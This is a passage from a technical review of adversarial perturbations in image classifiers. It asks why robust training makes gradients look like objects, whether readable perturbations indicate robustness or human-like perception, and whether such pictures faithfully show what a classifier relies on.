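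| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will label dogs in the test set as cats. Learning from the visible content therefore leads to wrong answers, so the 43.7% accuracy (guessing would give 10%) has to come from the perturbations. With random labels, the visible content should be uninformative, although Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little information about robust features leaks through.

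The experiment shows that perturbations carry information about the target class that holds for new photographs, but it doesn't show that this information would mean nothing to people. Menn and colleagues offer a partial explanation of the same result, in which the perturbations contain faint features of the target class that a person could identify, and the new network learns from those. If the useful information is incomprehensible, cleaning can't make an ordinary network's perturbation readable to an inspector without discarding what the network uses. If the information is partly a faint crest or stripe under noise, cleaning could make the perturbation easier to read.

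Ilyas and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that robust training turns the gradient towards the visible difference between classes. For example, two classes might have averages at plus and minus (1, 0.1), with a variance within each class of 1 in the first input and 0.01 in the second. The best classifier divides the difference in each input by that input's variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second input, although the classes differ ten times as much in the first. Robust training makes the classifier act as if both inputs varied more. The exact formula is more complicated, but if training added 1 to each variance, the weights would become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the angle between the gradient and the difference between the classes would shrink from 79 to about 5 degrees.

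In this model, the gradient comes to resemble the difference between two average images. This may not explain why a recognisable dog's face appears in a deep network's gradient, because dogs in photographs vary in position and pose, so their average is a blur.

### Smaller gradients

Menn and colleagues start from the gradient's size instead. If the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change roughly linearly, the inner maximum under an L2 limit is about

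J(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

Adversarial training penalises long gradients. Noise makes a gradient longer without making the classifier more accurate, so training should remove it. Menn and colleagues think the penalty also spreads weight over more of the image, which would fill in the missing parts of an object.

One explanation for why adversarial training spreads weight across pixels uses a linear classifier with two inputs that are always equal. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same output, but their L2 sizes are 1 and about 0.71, so a penalty on L2 size favours the even split. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly equal, so an ordinary network might put all its weight on one pixel of a tiger's stripe, while a robust network would use the whole stripe, which a person can recognise.

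This argument depends on the type of limit. Under an L∞ limit, the penalty is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty doesn't favour the even split. Yet Tsipras and colleagues obtained recognisable large perturbations from networks trained under either limit. Spreading is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason, though noise removal should work under both. Menn and colleagues suggested the idea but did not test it.

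Some support comes from networks that become robust without training on attacks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks built so that their output can never change by more than their input does, which caps the size of the gradient. Their gradients align with what people attend to, and following them can produce readable pictures of what the network has learned.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

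Shrinking a gradient does not by itself make it look like an object, since halving every value leaves the pattern unchanged. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, ask which part of the gradient shrinks. They assume that natural images form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Making a dog's ear slightly longer moves an image along this surface, while adding static moves it off.

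They define a model f as off-manifold robust, to a degree ρ, if

average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ÷ average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ

where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it that points away from the surface. A small ρ means that little of the model's response to noise comes from the part that leaves the surface. For very small noise, they prove that this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface.

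Without some such robustness, nearly all of the gradient would lie off the surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the surface has about 20 dimensions, which is close to some estimates for a single class, a gradient in a random direction has 99.3% of its squared length off the surface, and that alone would make it look like static.

Standard robust training penalises sensitivity equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it would still remove mainly the off-surface part, because the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog but can lose sensitivity off the surface without becoming less accurate on natural images.

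For their main test, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using adversarial training, random noise, or a direct penalty on the gradient's length, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface around each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They added noise along the surface or away from it and measured how much the classifier's output changed. They also compared each classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the photograph to make it more probable. For this comparison, they used a similarity measure known to match human judgements fairly well.

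With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. Stronger training reduced sensitivity off the surface but left sensitivity along it about the same, and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. At the strongest settings, sensitivity along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar again. This pattern held for all the training methods.

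The gradient's size alone can't easily explain that rise and fall, because if only size mattered, a stronger penalty should keep improving the picture. Menn and colleagues could reply that an excessive penalty removes useful parts of the gradient along with the noise. That seems right, but it means the picture's quality depends on which parts of the gradient the penalty removes.

The theorem explains less than it may seem to, because for small noise, being robust off the surface and having a gradient along the surface are the same property. The substantive claims are that training produces this property and that people find such gradients meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues support the first claim with measurements but acknowledge that they have no rigorous derivation. For the second, they offer a similarity score and pictures but no tests with human viewers. They also propose that the gradient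 follows only the part of the image relevant to the class. In a version of MNIST with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each picture, noise on the letter affected a robust network much less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was larger than in an ordinary network.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a related explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, based on how many different images a network accepts as a class. They repeatedly started from random static and followed the gradient until a network was 90% confident in a chosen class, then estimated along how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the images it confidently classifies as "cat" can differ from each other in almost any way. For the most robust of the 18 networks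 they tested, it was about 250, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

Their pictures also show that some robustness isn't enough to make the results recognisable. One network classified 43% of test images correctly under attack, and its pictures still looked like noise for all ten classes. At 60%, the dog and the horse were recognisable, and at 71% the deer was too. These pictures started from static, which is a harder test than altering a photograph that already contains an animal.

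### Superposition

More recent work studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting many features share the same neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activities, and these directions overlap. Suppose the feature "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of those features by 0.1 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 without adding anything catlike.

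Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think ordinary perturbations could look like noise because they combine many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. If adversarial training reduces this overlap, an attacker has to change the target features themselves. In small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more overlap, or superposition, made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced it.

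Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks of varying robustness. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activity using a small number of features at a time. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They can think of no other explanation, but the activity of a robust network may vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

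Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, they used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two units, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They treat recognisable gradients as a separate question and leave the effect of adversarial training on overlap to future work. Superposition may therefore explain why perturbations work, but no one has yet directly tested whether it explains what they look like.

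### Have the explanations been compared?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that tests these explanations against one another, and some of them could be true together. A non-robust feature could be one that points off the surface of natural images, and removing it would also shorten the gradient. The clearest disagreement is about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it.

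Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the explanation based on the training data. They altered unrelated photographs until a robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original training photographs. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, even with a different network design. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the new classifier was accurate but almost not robust at all. Changing the data was therefore enough to change the robustness. A defender of superposition could reply that a network has less to pack together when its training data contain fewer useful features.

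Separating the gradient's size from its direction looks easier. Researchers could penalise only the part of the gradient that points off the surface in one group of networks, and only the part along it in another. They could then adjust the penalties until the gradients are equally long and ask people what they see. Srinivas and colleagues already have most of the tools for this. Their rise-and-fall result is the best current evidence that direction matters, but it depends on one estimate of the surface and an automatic measure of similarity.

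### A picture from a robust substitute

Many classifiers in use are not robust, partly because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and, when training data is plentiful, tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. An inspector could train a robust version of such a classifier on the same data, and its perturbations would be easier to read, but they would describe the robust version rather than the classifier being inspected.

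All the explanations above involve a change in what the network responds to, so a robust substitute does not respond to the same things as the deployed classifier. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, the accurate classifier averages the weak inputs and ignores the first input, while the robust classifier uses only the first. If the accurate classifier were the deployed one, a picture made from the robust classifier would show the inspector the input that the deployed classifier ignores. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that, as long as a model relies on non-robust features, an explanation of it cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

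That may be too strong for classifiers that use both kinds of feature, because a readable picture could accurately show part of what the model does. But the inspector can't tell from the substitute which part that is. Suppose a hospital's X-ray classifier relies on a faint texture left by one scanner. Adversarial training could remove that reliance, because small changes can erase the texture. The substitute's pictures would then show lungs and ribs, and the inspector would wrongly clear the classifier the hospital uses.

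## Do recognisable perturbations show that a classifier is robust or sees as people do?

Adversarial training tends to make perturbations recognisable, so an inspector who sees a recognisable one may infer that the classifier is robust, or even that it recognises objects much as people do. Both conclusions are about how the classifier behaves on other images, which researchers can check directly.

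### A defence with readable perturbations

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesise that a model whose perturbations typically look interpretable to people will also be robust. They built a classifier to support this hypothesis. It receives four copies of a small photograph at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, small shifts and slight colour changes. It also uses the network's intermediate layers. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the network's final prediction left most of the earlier layers' predictions unchanged. For example, when an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the prediction from some layers was still "dog". Their defence combines the layers' predictions using a rule that stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

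This classifier's perturbations contain patterns that are easy to recognise. One attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and another turned the white of a cloud into the snow on a mountain. Attacks that started from a plain grey image also produced recognisable objects. The paper prints four pictures for each of 100 classes to show that the good ones were not hand-picked.

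Fort and Lakshminarayanan then measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and let it change each value by at most 8/255. Without adversarial training, their best versions reached about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With some adversarial training, they reached 78% and 51%, better than any published classifier in their comparison.

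Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. Its measured robustness was close to the figures reported with the code under AutoAttack, but much lower under stronger tests.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Robust accuracy, stronger tests (%) |
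|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 61.8 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1 | 47.9 | 13.6 |

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit, because an attack can miss perturbations that exist. The classifier's gradients were as readable as its designers had reported, but it had little robustness. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had readable gradients and little robustness.

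These figures come from a corrected version of the evaluation, made after *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reported that the first version allowed perturbations far above the limit. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the largest versions of the defence, which are not public. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence than the one in the first evaluation.

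Fort's more interesting objection is that some of these "successful" attacks may also change what people see. When a lecture audience saw an attacked house and an attacked sea with a short list of classes, they chose "road" and "mountain", as the classifier had. If the picture now looks like a road to people, it seems harsh to count the classifier's answer as an error. But two images and a short list are weak evidence, given how much the answer options can raise agreement. This objection could explain the fall from 62% to 11% only if about half of the photographs also changed class for people. Neither side tested that. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues printed are readable, but others don't seem to be.

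As in the pictures by Tsipras and colleagues, the readable changes were also far larger than those the classifier is supposed to withstand. The changes for the pear and the cloud were up to 128/255, sixteen times the limit in the robustness test. A large change towards "apple" can look like an apple even when a much smaller, unreadable change would already have made the classifier answer wrongly.

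### Readable pictures of fragile classifiers

The way an attack builds its perturbation can make the result recognisable even when the classifier has had no robust training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed this with ordinary ImageNet classifiers by building the perturbation as a sum of components at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, all enlarged to full size and adjusted together. The results looked like their target classes.

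One value in the 28×28 component controls a block of about 64 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of about 64 pixel gradients. That sum is 64 times as large as a single pixel gradient if they all agree in sign, but only about 8 times as large if their signs are random. This rough calculation suggests that the coarse components respond mainly to patterns that extend over many pixels, which would explain why the attack produces shapes where it would otherwise produce noise.

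Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used the same approach on CLIP, a family of networks that score how well an image matches a caption. Small perturbations easily fool CLIP networks, yet the method produced detailed volcanoes and winter streets, though it also needed random shifts and noise during the search. When Salvatore and colleagues instead followed the gradient of a CLIP network pixel by pixel, the images for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters all looked like noise. The classifier still has some influence on the picture, since Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP networks gave much worse images than others, for no obvious reason. But an inspector who gets a readable picture by this method learns almost nothing about robustness.

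Something similar may happen in the "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifier, which makes smaller copies of the photograph before the network processes it. If shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, the gradient that passes back through the smallest copy is the same for every pixel in a block. That would make the perturbation smoother whether or not the network is robust.

### Training for readable gradients

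There is also good evidence in favour of the hypothesis. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images, and then measured whether they had become robust. For each training image x they minimised

J(x, y) + λ · Σ_c [1 − cos(∇ₓf_c(x), g(x, c))]

where f_c is the network's score for class c, and g(x, c) is a direction in which x should come to look more like c. The cosine compares only directions, so the extra term does not directly reward a shorter gradient. The number λ sets how much alignment counts.

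The correct directions are unknown, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest are the directions from x towards the average image of class c and towards an arbitrary training image of that class. A more principled one, computed with a diffusion model, is the direction that makes x more probable as an image of class c minus the direction that makes x more probable as an image of any kind. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

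| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 (%) | Robust accuracy, L∞ limit 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment with a diffusion model gave a robust accuracy of 66%, compared with 46% for adversarial training under the same L2 limit. When Ganz and colleagues raised λ, the pictures looked more like the target classes and robust accuracy rose too.

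Because this is an experiment and not a comparison of existing models, it supports the causal claim that training for aligned gradients makes a network more robust. It is less clear that the gradients' readability causes the improvement. Pointing every gradient for "ship" towards one arbitrary photograph of a ship still gave 46.6% accuracy under the L2 limit, although few people would say that direction shows what makes something a ship. Perhaps any smooth, image-like direction would help, which could be tested by training with smooth but meaningless directions. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye, and they measured robustness with AutoAttack, which had greatly overestimated the robustness of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence. That problem is less likely here because Ganz and colleagues used networks with a standard design.

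The experiment and the failed defence are consistent if readability tends to go with robustness across models, with some exceptions. The defence is only a partial exception, since its 11% is still more than the 0% of an ordinary network, and even the best aligned network in the table misclassified about three quarters of the photographs under the L∞ limit. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also reports that its more robust models generally had more recognisable structure in their gradients. Salvatore and colleagues found an exception in the other direction, a fairly robust network that produced only noise.

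A readable picture is stronger evidence that a classifier is robust when fragile classifiers rarely give one. Suppose that 20 of 100 classifiers are robust, and that an ordinary attack gives a readable picture for 18 of these and for 8 of the 80 fragile ones. A readable picture then raises the probability that a classifier is robust from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%. If the inspector uses a method that gives readable pictures for all 100, the probability stays at 20%. A readable picture is also uninformative for a classifier whose input stage smooths the gradient, because the inspector should compare it with other classifiers of that kind, which give readable pictures whether or not they are robust.

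### Agreement with people

The second inference also has some support. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations from ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50. They showed the altered photographs for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose among nine groups of animals. The perturbations had an L2 size of up to 30, an average change of about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. At that size, untargeted perturbations from a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Targeted perturbations led people to choose the target animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

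A robust network can be used to find image changes that people respond to and that would be hard to find otherwise. The match between networks and people is imperfect, because people needed perturbations about twice as strong as the networks did. More importantly, a classifier and a person can respond to the same change in one photograph and still disagree about many other images.

Ordinary test photographs rarely reveal such disagreements. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) describe a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It would agree with people on nearly every test photograph. Golan and colleagues therefore generate images that two classifiers confidently assign to different classes. A person can't agree with both, so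 every answer counts against at least one of them. With handwritten digits, when one of the two classifiers was adversarially trained with an L2 limit, the images showed traces of readable digits, and people tended to give the same answer as that classifier.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four ImageNet classifiers made robust by adversarial training, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each of the six pairs of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one classifier assigned to class A and the other to class B. They used eight classes, such as "lion", "golden retriever" and "garbage truck", which form 56 ordered combinations. Each pair of classifiers had three pictures per combination, for a total of 1,008 images. The generator keeps the pictures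 object-like, so people usually have something to recognise. Sixty participants each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classes, and every image got ten judgments.

The four classifiers predicted individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make them disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched those individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten participants agreed.

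On each image, exactly one of the two classifiers matches the person's choice, so the two rates for a pair must add up to 100%, and the four classifiers must average about 50% whatever people answer. The 50% therefore doesn't show that robust classifiers predict people's choices no better than chance. The finding is that none of the four stood out. If one had matched people as well as other people do, it would have scored about 87% in each of its three pairs, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

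The images are also a harsh test because researchers searched for each classifier's own peculiarities to make them, and nobody can run such a search on a person. Reznik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers therefore judge the images somewhat as people do, but they differ from people more than people differ from each other. More robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

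The study did not include ordinary classifiers, so it does not show that adversarial training fails to bring classifiers closer to people. It also did not ask anyone to say what they saw in a perturbation. It bears indirectly on the inspector's inference, because robust classifiers tend to have readable perturbations and yet often disagree with people about unusual images. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only for images close to natural photographs and does not specify where the boundaries between classes should lie further out.

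A perturbation also shows only what a classifier responds to, whereas seeing as people do includes ignoring what people ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks ignore the same things as people. They started from noise and changed it until a network's internal activity matched its activity for a natural image, which made the two images nearly equivalent to the network. When the activity was matched at a late layer, people often could not recognise the resulting image. Changes in training, including some intended to improve robustness, made these images easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did. A network's vulnerability to attack did not fully predict how recognisable its images were.

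A readable perturbation from an ordinary attack is a reason to expect some robustness and some overlap with what people see, but it measures neither. To measure robustness, an inspector has to attack the classifier with tests suited to its design. Agreement with people is inexpensive to measure. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, so their 10,080 judgments cost roughly $250 in pay.

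## Does the picture show what the inspected classifier relies on?

A shark's fin that is clearly visible in a perturbation may not matter to the classifier, even if the perturbation fools it. The fin might come from other networks, from the photograph or from the method that made the picture. The classifier might also be responding to a nearby pattern that nobody notices.

### What averaging removes

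Averaging over networks gave the clearest pictures from ordinary classifiers. Leaving out the noisy copies, each network's perturbation is again a shared part s plus its own part aᵢ, and the average over m networks is

s + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)/m

Averaging over m = 270 networks reduces each network's own part to 1/270 of its strength. Suppose the inspected network relies on a watermark that the other 269 ignore, and its perturbation changes the watermark's pixels by 0.02. In the average, that change is 0.00007, about a fiftieth of a brightness step. Raising the contrast doesn't make the watermark stand out, because it also amplifies the noise left by the other networks' own parts, which don't cancel completely. If those parts are independent and also about 0.02 in size, the noise at the same pixels is 0.02/√270 ≈ 0.0012, about sixteen times the change at the watermark.

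None of the four networks that Menn and colleagues attacked with their averaged perturbations was among the 270 sources, so these networks had zero weight in the average. The pictures therefore could not show anything peculiar to VGG-16, for example.

Averaging can still reveal a fault that many networks share. If 100 of the 270 had picked up the watermark from the same training photographs, it would keep 37% of its strength in the average and might well be visible. The inspector would then learn that the training data have a problem, but not whether the inspected classifier is one of the 100.

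### An echo of the photograph

The negative of the photograph that appears in averaged untargeted perturbations may reflect the photograph's edges more than the network's decision. The same worry arose earlier about saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

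"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of whether a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect a classifier's output, depends on what the network learned. The first test replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputes the map at each stage. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Plain input gradients changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, did not change in the first test even when every layer was random.

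Maps that multiply the gradient by the photograph still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomising the network, and their absolute values still resembled the original map. But their signed values lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the randomisation began. A viewer who sees only absolute values could therefore miss that most of the network has been randomised, which is a reason to display a perturbation with its signs.

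In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show why Guided Backprop reproduces the input photograph. They consider a layer of random filters, each of which responds to a small patch of the photograph. The filters least like the patch respond negatively, and the network sets those responses to zero. The filters that remain active slightly resemble the patch, so their average reproduces it. The true gradient multiplies each active filter by a weight from the later layers. If those weights are random, about half are negative, so the filters cancel and the result is noise. Guided Backprop drops the negative weights, so the filters don't cancel and the photograph reappears, whichever class is chosen.

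In a trained VGG-16, the recovery was only partial, because its filters don't respond to patches without edges. Nie and colleagues also perturbed a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 labelled it "busby". The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same.

This mostly favours perturbations, since gradient-based attacks follow the true gradient. But even the true gradient can mislead, as Adebayo and colleagues show with a very small network whose single 3 × 3 filter is random. Its gradient still picks out edges, because the gradient at each pixel depends only on where the filter is active nearby, and that pattern is uniform in flat regions and changes at an edge.

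Averaging over networks might also bring back some of the cancelled photograph, because networks that classify a photograph correctly all respond to it, much as the active filters all respond to a patch. But Nie and colleagues recovered the image only when the patches were small. When each unit received the whole image, 4,096 units gave only noise. Averaging over 270 networks that each receive the whole photograph seems closer to this case, so this evidence doesn't justify calling the recognisable sharks a pure echo of the photograph.

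Running the same procedure on 270 networks trained with shuffled labels would test this directly. If sharks still appeared, they could not have come from anything the networks had learned about sharks.

A picture that shows what the classifier relies on should change when the weights are randomised, but passing this test doesn't establish that it shows this. A picture produced by feeding the weights into a random-number generator would also change completely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reads more into the test. It reports that its maps changed when the weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees.

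### Visible parts and effective parts

Even if the shape in the picture comes from the inspected network, it may not be what changes the answer. Suppose the earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 weights of 0.001 or −0.001, is given a perturbation with two parts. The first is a smooth, visible shape that raises 15,000 values by 0.02. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the shape, most of its effect cancels, and it moves the score by about √15,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002. The second is static that changes every value by only 0.002, half a brightness step, with signs that match the weights. It moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.002 ≈ 0.3, more than a hundred times as much as the shape, although the shape is what a person would see.

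A simple control for the masking effect is to subtract a faint copy of the object itself, scaled to the same size as the perturbation. If this causes few errors, the readable negative cannot be the main reason the perturbation works.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are those that carry information about the class. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets. One kept a top-ranked share of the pixels and the other an equally large bottom-ranked share, with the remaining pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

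For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever the share was below 40%. Simpler ordinary networks gave the expected result on photographs of house numbers, but on small pictures of clothing their rankings were mostly no better than random. Robust networks gave broadly the expected result on all four datasets, and training with larger perturbations increased the difference. Shah and colleagues got similar results with gradients of the loss, which most attacks use.

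Because this test retrains the network, it can show which parts of the images contain information about the class, but not which parts the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore also built images in which they knew which part determined the class. Each has a handwritten 0 or 1, which sets the class, and a square pattern unrelated to it, placed one above the other in random order. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients marked both the digit and the square, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit.

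When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary gradients marked only the top. Shah and colleagues conclude that an ordinary gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, and call this feature leakage. It can happen even in a small version of their example, where an image has ten values, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum of the first five values always gives the right class, and its gradient is 1 for all five, although four of them are zero in any given image.

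If an attacker can shift every value by up to 0.35, the five shifts can add up to 1.75, enough to reverse a sum of 1. A classifier that ignores every value between −0.35 and 0.35 still classifies correctly under this attack, and its gradient is zero except at the value that carries the signal. In Shah and colleagues' version of this experiment, the robust networks' gradients also marked only that value.

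A mark on an empty part of an image shows that the network would react if part of a digit appeared there. It misleads an inspector who takes it to mean that the network used that part of this image. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies only on the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. But people inspect a classifier because it may fall short of that ideal, and the distinguishing parts can include a background that correlates with the class in the data.

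### Readability from outside the network

Some methods make a picture readable by smoothing it, by searching only among images that a generator can produce, or by matching statistics of natural images. Suppose a method looks for a picture x with a high "cat" score g·x, and subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)‖x − μ‖² for its distance from a typical cat photograph μ. The best picture is

x = μ + g/λ

A stronger penalty λ makes the picture look more like a cat and reduces the classifier's influence on it. The pictures for two classifiers with weights g₁ and g₂ would differ only by (g₁ − g₂)/λ. Real methods don't use a single photograph in this way, but an inspector can make the same comparison by running the method on a second network, or on one with random weights, and seeing what changes.

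Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that when a generator is used to make a picture, it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the generator. Their method uses no generator and instead adjusts an image until the activity it causes inside the network is distributed like the activity caused by real reference images. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. The results look much more like objects than those of earlier methods.

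However, the reference photographs can add content that the classifier doesn't rely on. If most photographs of a fish also show an angler's hands, the hands will activate the network whether or not its answer depends on them. Görgün and colleagues discuss this problem for units inside the network, using the example of grass behind an animal. They reduce it by weighting the activity by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the picture depends on how good that estimate is.

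### Why the gradient of one logit can show anything

A picture can also mislead without any added smoothing or reference images, if it comes from the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a property of softmax. Let f₁ and f₂ be the logits for "cat" and "dog". The probability of "cat" is

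p₁ = exp(f₁) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂))

With logits of (2, 1), the softmax probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to both logits multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. If g(x) is 3 for this image, the logits become (5, 4) and the probabilities are still 73% and 27%. The same holds for every image, so the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original.

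But the gradient of the "cat" logit has changed from ∇f₁ to ∇f₁ + ∇g. Nothing restricts g, so it could be the weighted sum k·(t·x), where t is a picture of a teapot and k is a large number. Its gradient is k·t, so the gradient of every logit would show a teapot for every photograph, even if the network had never learned to recognise teapots.

The gradient of the loss escapes this. For the label "cat", the loss is J = −log p₁ = −f₁ + log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)), and its gradient is

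∇J = −∇f₁ + p₁∇f₁ + p₂∇f₂ = p₂(∇f₂ − ∇f₁)

which is 0.27 × (∇f₂ − ∇f₁) here. Adding g adds ∇g to both logit gradients, and the difference stays the same. With more classes, the shift contributes −∇g plus ∇g times the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so it cancels again. Attacks that follow the loss, or the difference between two logits, are therefore safe from this manipulation, while pictures that maximise one logit are not. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies a similar idea to maps like Grad-CAM, which start from a logit, and shows how to modify a network to exploit it. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so passing them does not protect against this.

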